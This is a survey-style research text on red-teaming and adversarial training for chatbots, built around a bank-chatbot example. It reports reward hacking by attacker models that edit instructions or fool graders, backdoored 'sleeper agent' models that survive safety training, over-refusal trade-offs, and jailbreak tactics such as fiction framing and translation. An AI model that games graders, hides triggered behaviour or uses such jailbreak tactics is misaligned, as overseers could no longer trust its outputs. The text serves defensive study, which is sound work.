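Without S, the attacker could collect its reward with harmless questions, asking the chatbot about mortgages, then opening hours, then the history of the bank, because each question would be new. Adding the terms leaves a mild form of this problem even with S included, since a new attack that fails still earns 0.45. That can help early in training, when almost nothing works and the attacker needs some reward for exploring. Multiplying the terms removes this reward for failed attacks and gives near-copies almost no reward.

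Without D, the attacker finds something that works and repeats it, as Gopher did with its invisibility questions. Perez and colleagues limited this by penalising the attacker for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and difficult as those of paid human attackers, but it succeeded less often.

Newer models still have the problem. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker in three separate runs, rewarding it only for success, while the assistant it attacked was also learning. By the end, the attacks it wrote for the same harmful request were 37% to 39% less varied than at the start, by a measure of text similarity. Over the same period, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original assistant rose from at most 4% of the 26 test requests to between 58% and 85%.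 None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical, but 63% of the successes late in training did.

Part of that narrowing came with longer messages, and the loss was smaller, between 28% and 32%, among attacks of similar length. Tava didn't run a version with a diversity reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have helped. In two of the three runs, the attacks became more varied at first, so a developer who checked only the early results would have missed the narrowing.

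Without V, the attacker can earn reward by cheating. Suppose the exercise allows it to write only the customer's messages, but the software also lets it edit the bank's instructions. It could delete the rule against recommending investments, and the chatbot would then name a fund without doing anything wrong. Or the attacker could write the recommendation itself and ask the chatbot to translate it, and a careless grader would count that as a success. Neither attack would teach the chatbot anything useful. OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red gets a reward of 0 for an invalid attack (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

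A score of zero for cheating may not be low enough if an honest failure also scores zero, because the attacker then has no reason to prefer an honest attempt. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, gave −0.2 for output too badly formatted to contain a usable attack, 0 for a proper attack that failed and 1 for one that succeeded. These values worked better than the others they tried, but the penalty applies only to bad formatting. To stop an attacker from deleting the bank's rule, the developer has to check what the attacker changed, or not give it access in the first place.

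All of this applies both when the assistant stays fixed while the attacker trains and when the two train together in self-play, as in *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025). In self-play, the narrowing also affects the assistant, because it gets practice only on the trick it keeps facing.

### Goals, graders and earlier attempts

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), addresses the lack of variety in automated attacks by separating the choice of what to attack from the task of working out how.

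They first had a language model produce thousands of goals, either by brainstorming or by rewriting attacks that people had written for an older dataset. Each goal came with a yes-or-no question for a second language model, the grader. For the bank, the goal might be to get a fund recommendation inside a piece of fiction, and the question might be "Does this text recommend a specific fund?" The attacker's reward for success was the grader's probability of answering yes. An attacker with thousands of different goals can't meet them all with one question about being invisible.

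Separate graders were essential for prompt injection. A single general classifier can recognise offensive text in any context, but it can't recognise when a model has obeyed an injection, because that depends on what the user asked for. A reply that urges daily exercise is fine if the user asked about fitness, but it is a failure if the model gave the advice only because of a hidden instruction in a web page.

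Even with different goals, the attacker could still repeat one tactic, such as putting every goal into the same kind of satirical article. So Beutel and colleagues gave it five attempts at each goal in training and ten in testing. It could see its earlier attempts and whether they had worked, and from the second attempt on, it got a higher reward for trying something different from them.

To measure difference, the researchers turned each attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. An attack's difference score was 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt. In the full version of the method, the researchers first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal. What remained mostly reflected style, so the attacker couldn't earn a reward just by changing the subject.

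Two more reward terms closed loopholes. The first rewarded the attacker for staying close, on its first attempt, to an example written for that goal, which kept it from converging on one attack for every goal. The second penalized length, because the attacker had learned to pass as original by adding random text. The researchers multiplied all the terms so that a high score on one couldn't make up for a low score on another. They also kept the length term from falling below 0.5, because a reward too close to zero slows down learning.

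The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024. The success rate is the share of attempts that drew a reply OpenAI's content filter flagged as unsafe, averaged over ten tries at each goal. Higher style diversity means the attacks were less alike.

| How the attacker was built | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example, no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.67 |
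| Reward for success only, as in Perez and colleagues | 96% | 0.05 |
| Separate goals and graders | 89% | 0.31 |
| Same, plus reward for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.38 |
| Same, with difference measured on style | 79% | 0.48 |

The first two rows show results with a term missing from the attacker's reward. The prompted attacker wrote varied messages that almost never worked, while the attacker rewarded only for success wrote nearly the same message every time. The full method kept most of that attacker's success and produced far more varied messages. Its score in the last column is somewhat inflated because it trained on that measure. Results also varied a lot between runs.

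A bigger problem in the jailbreak tests was that the attacks mostly missed their goals. The reward for success averaged the scores from the goal's own grader and the general content filter, so an attacker could earn half of it by drawing any unsafe reply, which was easier than meeting the goal. Both methods that rewarded difference succeeded only 3% of the time by the goals' own graders. A developer who wanted attacks on one particular rule, like the bank's, would have got mostly attacks on something else. In the prompt injection tests, success depended only on the goal's grader, and the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone. Beutel and colleagues also warned that an attacker can succeed by fooling the grader instead of the assistant.

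Padmakumar and colleagues have since tested whether an attacker can handle goals it never trained on. They wrote each goal in plain language and had a large model produce a grading rubric for it, along with specific examples and ways to disguise the request. The attack success rate on the kinds of goals used in training rose from 34% to 85%, as judged by a language model that applied the rubrics. On new kinds of goals it rose only from 21% to 29%, as measured by separate detection programs. The success rate was zero on some of the new goals because the large model had changed their details, so the attacker pursued a different goal from the one the detector checked for. Adding a reward for diversity sometimes made the attacks both more successful and more varied, but sometimes made training collapse.

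### Where users' failure prompts come in

None of these methods requires reports from users. Perez and colleagues' single-question attackers learned entirely from questions the model had generated. But real failure prompts can improve a bad-user model in several ways.

Reported conversations can serve as examples for the simulated user to imitate. When Perez and colleagues moved from single questions to whole conversations, they put two human-written attacks in each prompt to the attacking model, drawn from 85 in which people had got at least seven offensive replies. A developer with thousands of reports could instead train a model on the users' messages. Gul and colleagues warn that such a model may reproduce personal details from those messages.

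A developer can also use failure prompts as starting points for new attacks. Beutel and colleagues took 5,000 attacks written by people and extracted a goal and a grading question from each. The original attacks would rarely have worked on GPT-4 Turbo, but they covered a wide range of harmful requests, and reinforcement learning then found wordings that worked. The developer can extract the tactic as well as the goal, as in WildTeaming, a project that collected tactics from real users' jailbreaks. In the bank customer's report, the goal is to get a fund recommendation and the tactic is to ask for fiction. The bad-user model can try other tactics for that goal, or use the same tactic against the bank's other rules. Extracting goals and tactics also makes it easier to leave out the customer's personal details, since the bad-user model doesn't need her name or her exact words.

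The developer can keep some failure prompts out of training and use them to test whether the simulated user resembles real ones. Naous and colleagues put all of a person's conversations in either the training set or the test set, so that the model couldn't do well by memorizing someone's habits. The developer can then test whether a detector can tell the simulated messages from the real ones. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of fault rates is more informative, because it checks whether simulated users expose the same weaknesses as real ones. A developer could apply a similar test to a bad-user model by running its attacks and the held-out reports against several versions of the chatbot, and checking whether the versions rank in the same order on both.

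This test is harder to interpret for hostile users than for ordinary ones. People mostly report attacks that worked, so the held-out reports aren't a fair sample of what attackers try. And a bad-user model that only produced attacks like the reported ones would add little to the reports. In Perez and colleagues' study, 37 of the 100 phrases that most often made the chatbot's replies offensive never appeared in the dataset of human attacks. If the bank's bad-user model never produces requests for fiction, it misses something real customers do. If it also produces requests that no customer has reported, some may be unrealistic, and others may be attacks that customers haven't thought of yet.

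## What theory says about learning from a finite set of failures

User reports and simulated attacks give the bank's developer a finite list of prompts, and training lowers the chatbot's average loss on that list. But a customer determined to get a fund recommendation can try any prompt, and he needs only one that works.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Suppose the list has n failure prompts, x₁ to xₙ, and L(x) is the chatbot's loss on prompt x. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be the probability that the chatbot misbehaves. Training tries to minimise the average:

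average loss = (L(x₁) + L(x₂) + … + L(xₙ)) / n

Robustness depends on the worst prompt in A, the set of all prompts an opponent could find:

worst-case loss = the largest L(x) for any x in A

A low average failure rate guarantees a low failure rate on the worst prompt only if the average is far below one divided by the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, an average of 0.001 could mean that the chatbot fails once in a thousand tries on every prompt, or that it always fails on one prompt and never on the other 999.

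The list must also cover A. Suppose every prompt in A is within distance d of some prompt on the list, and the loss never changes by more than k per unit of distance. Then:

worst-case loss ≤ (largest loss on the list) + k × d

It is hard to keep k × d small with language. If someone translates the bank customer's request into Welsh, nearly every word changes, so d is large if distance means the number of changed words. If distance means difference in meaning, d is very small, but the chatbot may treat the two versions very differently, which would make k large.

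Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model that has had adversarial training may refuse an elaborate machine-optimised attack, then comply when someone translates the same request or changes its tense. They attribute this to the gap between the prompts used in training and the much wider range that people could naturally write.

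Their remedy is to train on prompts from a second model that imitates this wider range. They find the small alteration to each prompt that causes the highest loss, then average those losses. They prove that this average differs from the one for real prompts by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε bounds the distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts. If M is 1 and ε is 0.05, the two averages differ by at most 0.1.

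Even if ε were zero, this would still be an average over prompts. A trick that appears in one prompt in a million adds at most a millionth to it, however reliably the trick works. The average is acceptable for estimating how many customers will get a bad answer, but it is much less useful if somebody is looking for the trick.

### Why reports are a biased sample

Reports also distort the picture of ordinary failures, because users are much more likely to notice some than others. Suppose the bank's chatbot recommends a fund 50 times in a month and misstates a fee 1,000 times. Customers report 40% of the recommendations, since a chatbot breaking its own rule is obvious and funny. They report only 0.2% of the wrong fees, because most people believe the figure. The developer gets 20 reports about funds and two about fees, although the wrong fees were 20 times as common.

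If the developer knew the reporting rates, it could correct for them by giving each fee report more weight. But no weighting can recover a failure that nobody reports. Some of the most serious jailbreaks may go unreported, because people who want to keep using them have a reason not to report them.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how many failures users let pass. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, after removing those tagged as adversarial or explicit. Claude found failures in 63% of them. The user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failures, the problem was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. One common type was a wrong answer that the chatbot gave confidently and the user accepted.

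The 79% is partly due to most conversations having only one user message, which left the user no chance to complain in the chat. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. But a user who complains in the chat may never press the report button, so reports could miss more failures than these figures suggest.

The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. No users saw these answers, so the classifier could only estimate which failures they would have missed.

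Some falsehoods may enter the data as successes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice, for example by sending a message it drafted. These users often regretted what they had done. We would expect this pattern if people mark down the mistakes they discover and reward the ones they believe, but each rating covered a whole conversation, so users may have been rating something else.

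### Estimating how many tactics are missing

A developer can estimate part of what the reports have missed with the Good-Turing method. The estimated chance that the next report will show a new kind of failure is the share of reports so far whose kind of failure has appeared exactly once. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

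Suppose the bank's developer sorts 1,000 jailbreak reports by tactic, and 120 of them each show a tactic that appears in no other report. The estimate is 120/1,000, so about 12% of further reports should show a new tactic. This works because we can treat each report in turn as the next to arrive, with the other 999 already seen. For 120 of the 1,000 reports, the tactic would be new.

The 12% is a share of future reports, and the number of unseen tactics can't be calculated from it alone. If each unseen tactic accounts for 0.01% of reports, there are 1,200 of them. The 12% also depends on how the developer sorts reports into tactics, since a developer who counts a story and a stage play as one tactic will find fewer tactics that appear only once.

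Near-copies also distort the estimate unless the developer has grouped them. Adding 1,000 copies of one popular jailbreak would halve the estimate to 6% (120/2,000), even though they add no information about other tactics.

Even with careful counting, the method assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single fixed distribution, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out. Attackers who react to fixes change that distribution. Suppose that, without a fix, the next 1,000 successful attacks would split as the estimate predicts. The developer then trains the chatbot on the known tactics, which stops 90% of the attacks that use them. The table shows how the reports change if only successful attacks produce one.

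| Situation | Reports of known tactics | Reports of new tactics | Share that are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 880 | 120 | 12% |
| Fix, and attackers don't adapt | 88 | 120 | 58% |
| Fix, and a quarter of the blocked attackers find a new tactic | 88 | 318 | 78% |

In the middle row, the share of new tactics rises only because the fix stopped the old tactics. In the last row, the number of reports of new tactics also rises, from 120 to 318. The developer could not have predicted this increase from the original 1,000 reports, because it depends on how attackers respond to a fix that did not yet exist.

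Software testers face a similar problem with *fuzzers*, programs that feed other software huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats faults and other program behaviours like species and uses ecologists' methods, including Good-Turing, to estimate how many remain undiscovered. In tests on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose later inputs.

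Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimates "systematically and substantially" understate the risk when a fuzzer adapts, because its chance of finding a particular error rises over time. A tester who trusted them might stop far too early. They developed estimates that allow for this adaptation, but designed them for a fuzzer whose search method the tester knows, and the bank's developer doesn't know how attackers will search.

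### Learning the rule or recognising the cases

The model can also learn the wrong lesson from the prompts that are on the list.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attributed the failures of safety training to two causes. The first is competing objectives, when the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. The second is that safety training generalises less widely than the model's capabilities. Using attacks based on these two ideas, they got GPT-4 and an early Claude model to give on-topic answers to harmful requests of the kind the developers had used in safety training.

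More failure prompts can help with the second cause by adding new kinds of input to safety training. They help less with the first, because the chatbot is still rewarded for writing the stories customers ask for. The developer can increase the reward for following the bank's rule, as OpenAI did with its rubrics for GPT-4, but too large an increase could make the chatbot refuse harmless stories.

Suppose that, after training, the bank's chatbot behaves well on every reported prompt. It may have learned not to recommend funds, or it may have learned to be careful only with prompts that resemble the reported ones, which feature an adviser, a client and two funds. Both versions have the same loss on the reported prompts, so the developer can't tell them apart from the training results. The developer would have to try the same request in another form, such as a poem, along with a harmless story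 about an adviser. A chatbot that has only learned to recognise the reported kind of prompt might recommend a fund in the poem and refuse to write the story.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) gave this worry some support. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger, called a *backdoor* trigger, appeared in the prompt. In one version, the model answered normally unless a tag at the start of the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and then it repeated a hostile phrase. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with RLHF, training on examples of good answers, and adversarial training.

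According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), none of these worked, and adversarial training taught the model to hide the behaviour better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, as evidence that adversarial training may teach models to recognise their triggers better. This could happen if the attacks used in training made the model misbehave without the real trigger, because penalising those responses would teach it to misbehave only when the exact tag is present.

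The researchers had planted the behaviour and tied it to a precise trigger. The bank's chatbot, by contrast, recommends funds in stories because its training didn't cover such requests well, and nobody has trained it to hide anything. The experiment therefore shows that a bad behaviour can survive adversarial training, but not how often this happens with the failures that users report.

Later work has also made the original result look less general. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers describe planting a similar backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama models. Training the models on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five, while training them to answer in the style of a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four. The researchers concluded that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to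 create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

However, when they trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training on helpful answers and came back as that training continued. A developer who tested such a model only once could have done so while the backdoor was absent. The researchers did not repeat the adversarial training, so that part of the original result is untested in their models.

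Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar effect without planting a trigger. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful or bigoted answers to unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The bad answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions. But when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 0.41% were bad, about ten times the rate without that format.

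The further training had greatly reduced the problem, though a little of it remained. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start produced a much larger contrast between formats. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, 22.3% of answers in the code-like format were bad, compared with less than 0.4% without that format. In both cases, the good examples were general conversations that looked nothing like the code. A developer who trains on the failure prompts corrects the model in the setting where it failed, which may work better. But these results are a reason to test a fix on prompts that resemble the original failure as well as on a standard set of questions.

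### What imperfect fixes can still achieve

A fix that leaves some attacks open can still make the attacker's work much harder. If it lowers a prompt's success rate from 25% to 1%, the attacker needs 100 tries on average instead of four. The extra tries take time and give the bank more chances to notice him.

Suppose each failed try carries a 5% chance that the bank blocks his account. With p as the chance of success on a single try, his chance of succeeding before he is blocked is:

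p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

This is 87% when p is 25%, but only 17% when p is 1%. The fix is more valuable with the monitoring than alone. In the earlier table, too, successful attacks fell from 1,000 to 406 even though a quarter of the blocked attackers found another way in.

This defence is weaker when attackers share what they find. One person can spend a week looking for a prompt that works reliably, and then everyone else can copy it until the developer fixes the failure.

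Defenders of adversarial training can also reply that the developer can keep adding to the list of failures by searching, after each round of training, for prompts that defeat the new model. This brings the training objective closer to the worst case, because the added prompts target the model's current weaknesses. If the search always found the worst remaining prompt, and training fixed it without undoing earlier fixes, the worst-case loss would eventually fall.

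Real searches are less thorough. Attackers trained only for success tend to settle on one tactic, and a bad-user model that does this will stop finding failures once the chatbot has learned to resist that tactic. The developer may then wrongly conclude that no attacker could find more. New user reports help because users search differently.

Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that changing the list helps. For each of about 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training. Adversarial training on these prompts made models considerably more robust than earlier methods that used fixed lists. They generated the prompts only once, so their result is more direct evidence for using a broader list than for repeating the search.

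## Experiments that train on prompts written by real users

The bank's developer has to measure how far a fix extends beyond the prompts used in training. Attacks written by people are already common training material, and Wallace and colleagues list attacks by hired testers and attacks on deployed products among the usual sources. The typical experiment trains a chatbot or a filter on some of these attacks and tests it on others the researchers held back. How informative the result is depends on how much the test attacks differ from the training attacks, and on whether the people who wrote the test attacks could try again after encountering the fix.

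### Paying people to break a chatbot

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of this experiment at Facebook. Their chatbot, BlenderBot, was trained largely on Reddit threads and could be offensive. They paid crowdworkers to chat naturally with it and similar bots while trying to provoke unsafe replies. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels.

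This produced 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Many workers began by swearing at the bot, which was little use because existing filters already caught it. After new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, workers drew more unsafe replies from the bots while writing fewer unsafe messages themselves.

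The researchers used the conversations to train a classifier and left the chatbot unchanged. If the classifier flagged the user's message or the bot's planned reply, the bot changed the subject. Human judges rated replies to 180 held-out conversations.

| System | Safe replies under attack | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | – |
| With a classifier trained on older data | 87.2% | 2.6% |
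| With a classifier also trained on the workers' conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement over the unfiltered chatbot came from adding a filter. Training the filter on the workers' conversations further reduced unsafe replies from 12.8% to 5.6%. The new classifier was also larger, but a larger classifier trained only on the older data was no better at recognising this kind of offence. Ordinary users also benefited because the bot changed the subject on them less often, and people found it about as engaging as before.

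Xu and colleagues also trained the chatbot itself to change the subject, using examples chosen by the older kind of classifier. The best version gave safe replies 78.3% of the time, a lower rate than when the same kind of classifier was used as a separate filter. A result for a filter therefore won't necessarily hold for a chatbot trained on the same failures.

The attackers in the test could not adapt to the system being tested. Workers had written the test conversations against earlier bots, and each new system only supplied the next reply. Yet the same study found that workers drew more unsafe replies later in a conversation, apparently because they had learned the weaknesses of the bot they were talking to.

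### Mining tactics from chat logs

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) drew on people who had attacked chatbots on their own initiative, rather than on paid crowdworkers. The researchers, at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and two other universities, searched two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They took single-message conversations that OpenAI's content filter had flagged, gave the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept about 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. Each of these prompts had therefore made at least one model fail, though not necessarily the one the user was talking to.

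The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from its disguise in every prompt in the set, labelled the tactics it recognised and described any new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers grouped these into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their descriptions, though a looser grouping would have given fewer. Prompts in three public datasets for safety training contained only about two tactics each, so training on them gave models little exposure to the way people actually attack.

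The researchers next had a language model write new training prompts by applying users' tactics to plainly harmful requests. Each rewrite combined two to seven tactics chosen at random, and two filters removed rewrites that had drifted off the subject or become harmless.

The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers, in four groups. For the bank, they would correspond to these:

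| Group | Number | Equivalent at the bank | Answer in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | "Which of these funds should I buy?" | Refusal |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | "What is a fund?" | Help |
| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | A story in which an adviser names a real fund | Refusal |
| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | A story in which an adviser explains fees | Help |

To test the data, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples and 50,000 from each group. The model learned by imitating the stored answers, without a reward model. The researchers had first removed refusals from the general examples, because some of them declined a harmful request and then fulfilled it.

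The next table compares this model with versions trained on other safety data. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, the share of test prompts that drew an answer a classifier judged harmful. The next two measure over-refusal, and the last scores general conversation out of 10.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful | Disguised harmful | Jailbreak templates from another collection | Plain harmless, refused | Disguised harmless, refused | General ability |
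|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% | 5.84 |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 6.10 |
| All four groups | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.29 |
| Harmful groups only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% | 6.06 |
| Plain groups only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% | 6.21 |
| Disguised groups only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 6.16 |
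| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% | 6.15 |

With all four groups, attack success fell steeply and over-refusal barely changed. This score showed no loss of general ability, and the model's win rate on a separate instruction-following test fell only from 75.9% to 74.6%.

The 1.7% is the weakest evidence among the low figures, because the same process generated the training and test prompts. The jailbreak templates are a harder test, since other people wrote them and a different team collected them. Their success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. The model trained on older public data did worse, at 27.3%, even though its data drew on the same collection of templates. The templates and the chat logs probably still overlap somewhat, because users copy jailbreaks from one another. Nobody in this experiment could revise an attack after the model refused it.

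Training on the older public datasets also made the model slightly more likely to answer plain harmful requests. The researchers suggest this happened because most of those datasets were preference data, and the better of two answers can still be a bad one to imitate. A developer who converts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into examples to imitate could make the same mistake.

### Why harmless lookalikes have to be in the data

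The model trained only on harmful prompts complied with the fewest disguised harmful requests, 0.2%, but it also refused 54.4% of the disguised prompts that were harmless. Every disguised prompt in its safety training was paired with a refusal, so the disguise alone predicted a refusal.

Training on the disguised prompts caused the fault. When the researchers trained the model only on plain harmful requests, it refused just 2.0% of disguised harmless prompts but answered 58.2% of disguised harmful ones, apparently because it had learned little about disguises.

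The lookalikes may also have improved security. Adding harmless prompts to the two harmful groups cut the success rate of the outside templates from 36.7% to 14.0%, and adding them to the disguised harmful group alone cut it from 44.3% to 16.0%. This is possibly because the model has to find the request under the disguise, as with OpenAI's paired requests for GPT-4, and this skill carries over to disguises it has never seen. The comparisons weren't designed to test this explanation, but the drop was large in both.

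As expected, the model trained without disguised prompts refused nearly all plain harmful requests but answered 57.5% of the disguised ones. More surprisingly, the model trained without plain prompts resisted elaborate jailbreaks but answered about a fifth of plain harmful requests. It seems to have learned to refuse a style of prompt. A developer who trains only on reported jailbreaks risks the same result, since people rarely report the blunt requests that a chatbot already refuses.

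It is unclear how much of this applies to other training methods. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The defence rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training also included two families of jailbreak. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. If a model can already detect that a disguised request is harmful, a small adjustment may be enough to make it refuse, whereas the Llama model in the WildJailbreak experiment had to learn to refuse almost from scratch.

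Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the Llama model much safer. But to get the right behaviour more than 95% of the time, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts, the researchers needed up to 60,000 examples alongside 150,000 general ones. Few developers of a bank chatbot will ever receive that many reports, which is a good reason to recombine the ones they have.

### What robustness costs in refused requests

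In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off on a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. They trained it to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text that arrives through a tool. Another language model generated the attacks used in training. Some training tasks were harmless requests that the attacking model had rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing one counted as a failure.

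| Training tasks | Resisted attacks | Did not over-refuse | Helpful in difficult safety conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless lookalikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

The lookalikes lowered robustness by 1.6 points but recovered 12 points on over-refusal and 16 on helpfulness. The tradeoff was even better in WildJailbreak, where attack success rose by 1.5 points and over-refusal fell by 53. Even with the lookalikes, GPT-5 Mini's win rate against the older o1 on questions typical of ChatGPT conversations fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for the style of answer that users like fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

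But these tests of over-refusal mostly used harmless prompts written in the same way as the training prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) also used harmless prompts from elsewhere to test detectors that screen incoming text for prompt injection. They added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. False alarms nearly disappeared on lookalikes written in the same way, but remained common on harmless prompts taken from public sources and restricted to topics close to security. One detector scored above 0.98 on the usual combined measure of catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect, and still blocked about a third of these public prompts.

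Making the detectors less sensitive did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every alarm threshold on the three kinds of detector they had trained, and none combined a score of at least 0.95 with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the outside prompts. With a score that high, the lowest false-alarm rates were between 23% and 28%. Adding more lookalikes of the same kind did not bring the rates down to 10%. They chose the outside prompts because they were likely to cause false alarms, so a typical user would see far fewer of them. The attacks in the study were fixed in advance, and no attacker got any feedback.

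Corrections for over-refusal, like corrections for jailbreaks, therefore work best on prompts that resemble the ones in training. Shire and Kim did not test whether lookalikes from the public sources would have helped. If so, a customer's complaint that the bank's chatbot refused an innocent story is as useful as a jailbreak report, because developers find it hard to invent the harmless prompts that real people write.

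### Multiplying one example into a thousand

A jailbreak can spread faster than a developer can retrain a chatbot. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much protection a developer can get from a single observed example by updating a separate filter instead of the chatbot.

Peng and colleagues generated their attacks by running six published jailbreak methods automatically, so the study simulates user reports and contains no real ones. For each method, the defender saw as few as one successful prompt. A language model summarised the strategy in that prompt and then wrote up to 1,000 variants that made other harmful requests, a step they call *proliferation*. They trained a filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, and placed it in front of three chatbots.

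The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that got through the filter and drew a harmful answer. With one example per method, this rate fell by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on new prompts from the same methods. It fell by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on an altered version of each method that the defender never saw, for instance one that put the request into a different code. Both reductions are averages across the three chatbots.

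Much of the filter's effectiveness came from the variants. With a filter trained only on the observed examples, repeated to reach the required number, familiar and altered attacks succeeded 12% of the time overall. With 1,000 variants per method, the rate was about 1.3%. The type of filter also mattered. A rival defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks, also did very well on the original methods but lost more of its effectiveness on the altered ones, as one would expect of rules tied to particular wording.

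The researchers set the filter's threshold to keep refusals near their earlier level, and refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they had trained the filter on other harmless prompts from WildChat, as they acknowledge. Most WildChat prompts also look nothing like a jailbreak, so the results don't show how the filter would treat the customer who wants a story about fees, which is the kind of request where WildJailbreak found the damage.

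The altered attacks, meant to simulate people adapting to a fix, were also part of the benchmark from the start, so nobody wrote them in response to this particular fix. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system works might find ways to exploit it. They add that the approach suits failures that each do little harm, because an attack has to succeed before the developer has an example to learn from.

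*CHASE* (2026) tested defences on attacks that were more than altered versions of those used in training. A model trained on attacks from one well-known program, which refines a prompt step by step, became much harder to break with that program. But averaged over all the attack methods tested, attack success fell by only 28.6%, compared with 43.2% when the same procedure used a broader set of attacks. The gap was widest for the methods that worked least like the one used in training.

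### Testing on attacks that came later

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-written jailbreaks by date, because a random test set would mix old and new attacks, while a deployed defence only faces prompts sent after it was trained. The collection covers February to December 2023 and contains 3,900 jailbreaks, mostly from a website where users posted and voted on them, and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat.

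A detector trained only on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week cut the overall miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless prompts. Nobody had to label the new data, because the detector's own guesses from the previous week worked as well as correct labels.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, but the way Piet and colleagues built the collection may have made them seem to change more slowly than they really do. About 3,000 of the 3,900 prompts came from 76 templates, sampled by popularity and paired with different harmful requests, so a template from the first month could reappear in the test months. Self-labelling also needed enough human labels to start from. With one week of human labels instead of a month, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks even at a looser false-alarm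 rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% when the labels were correct.

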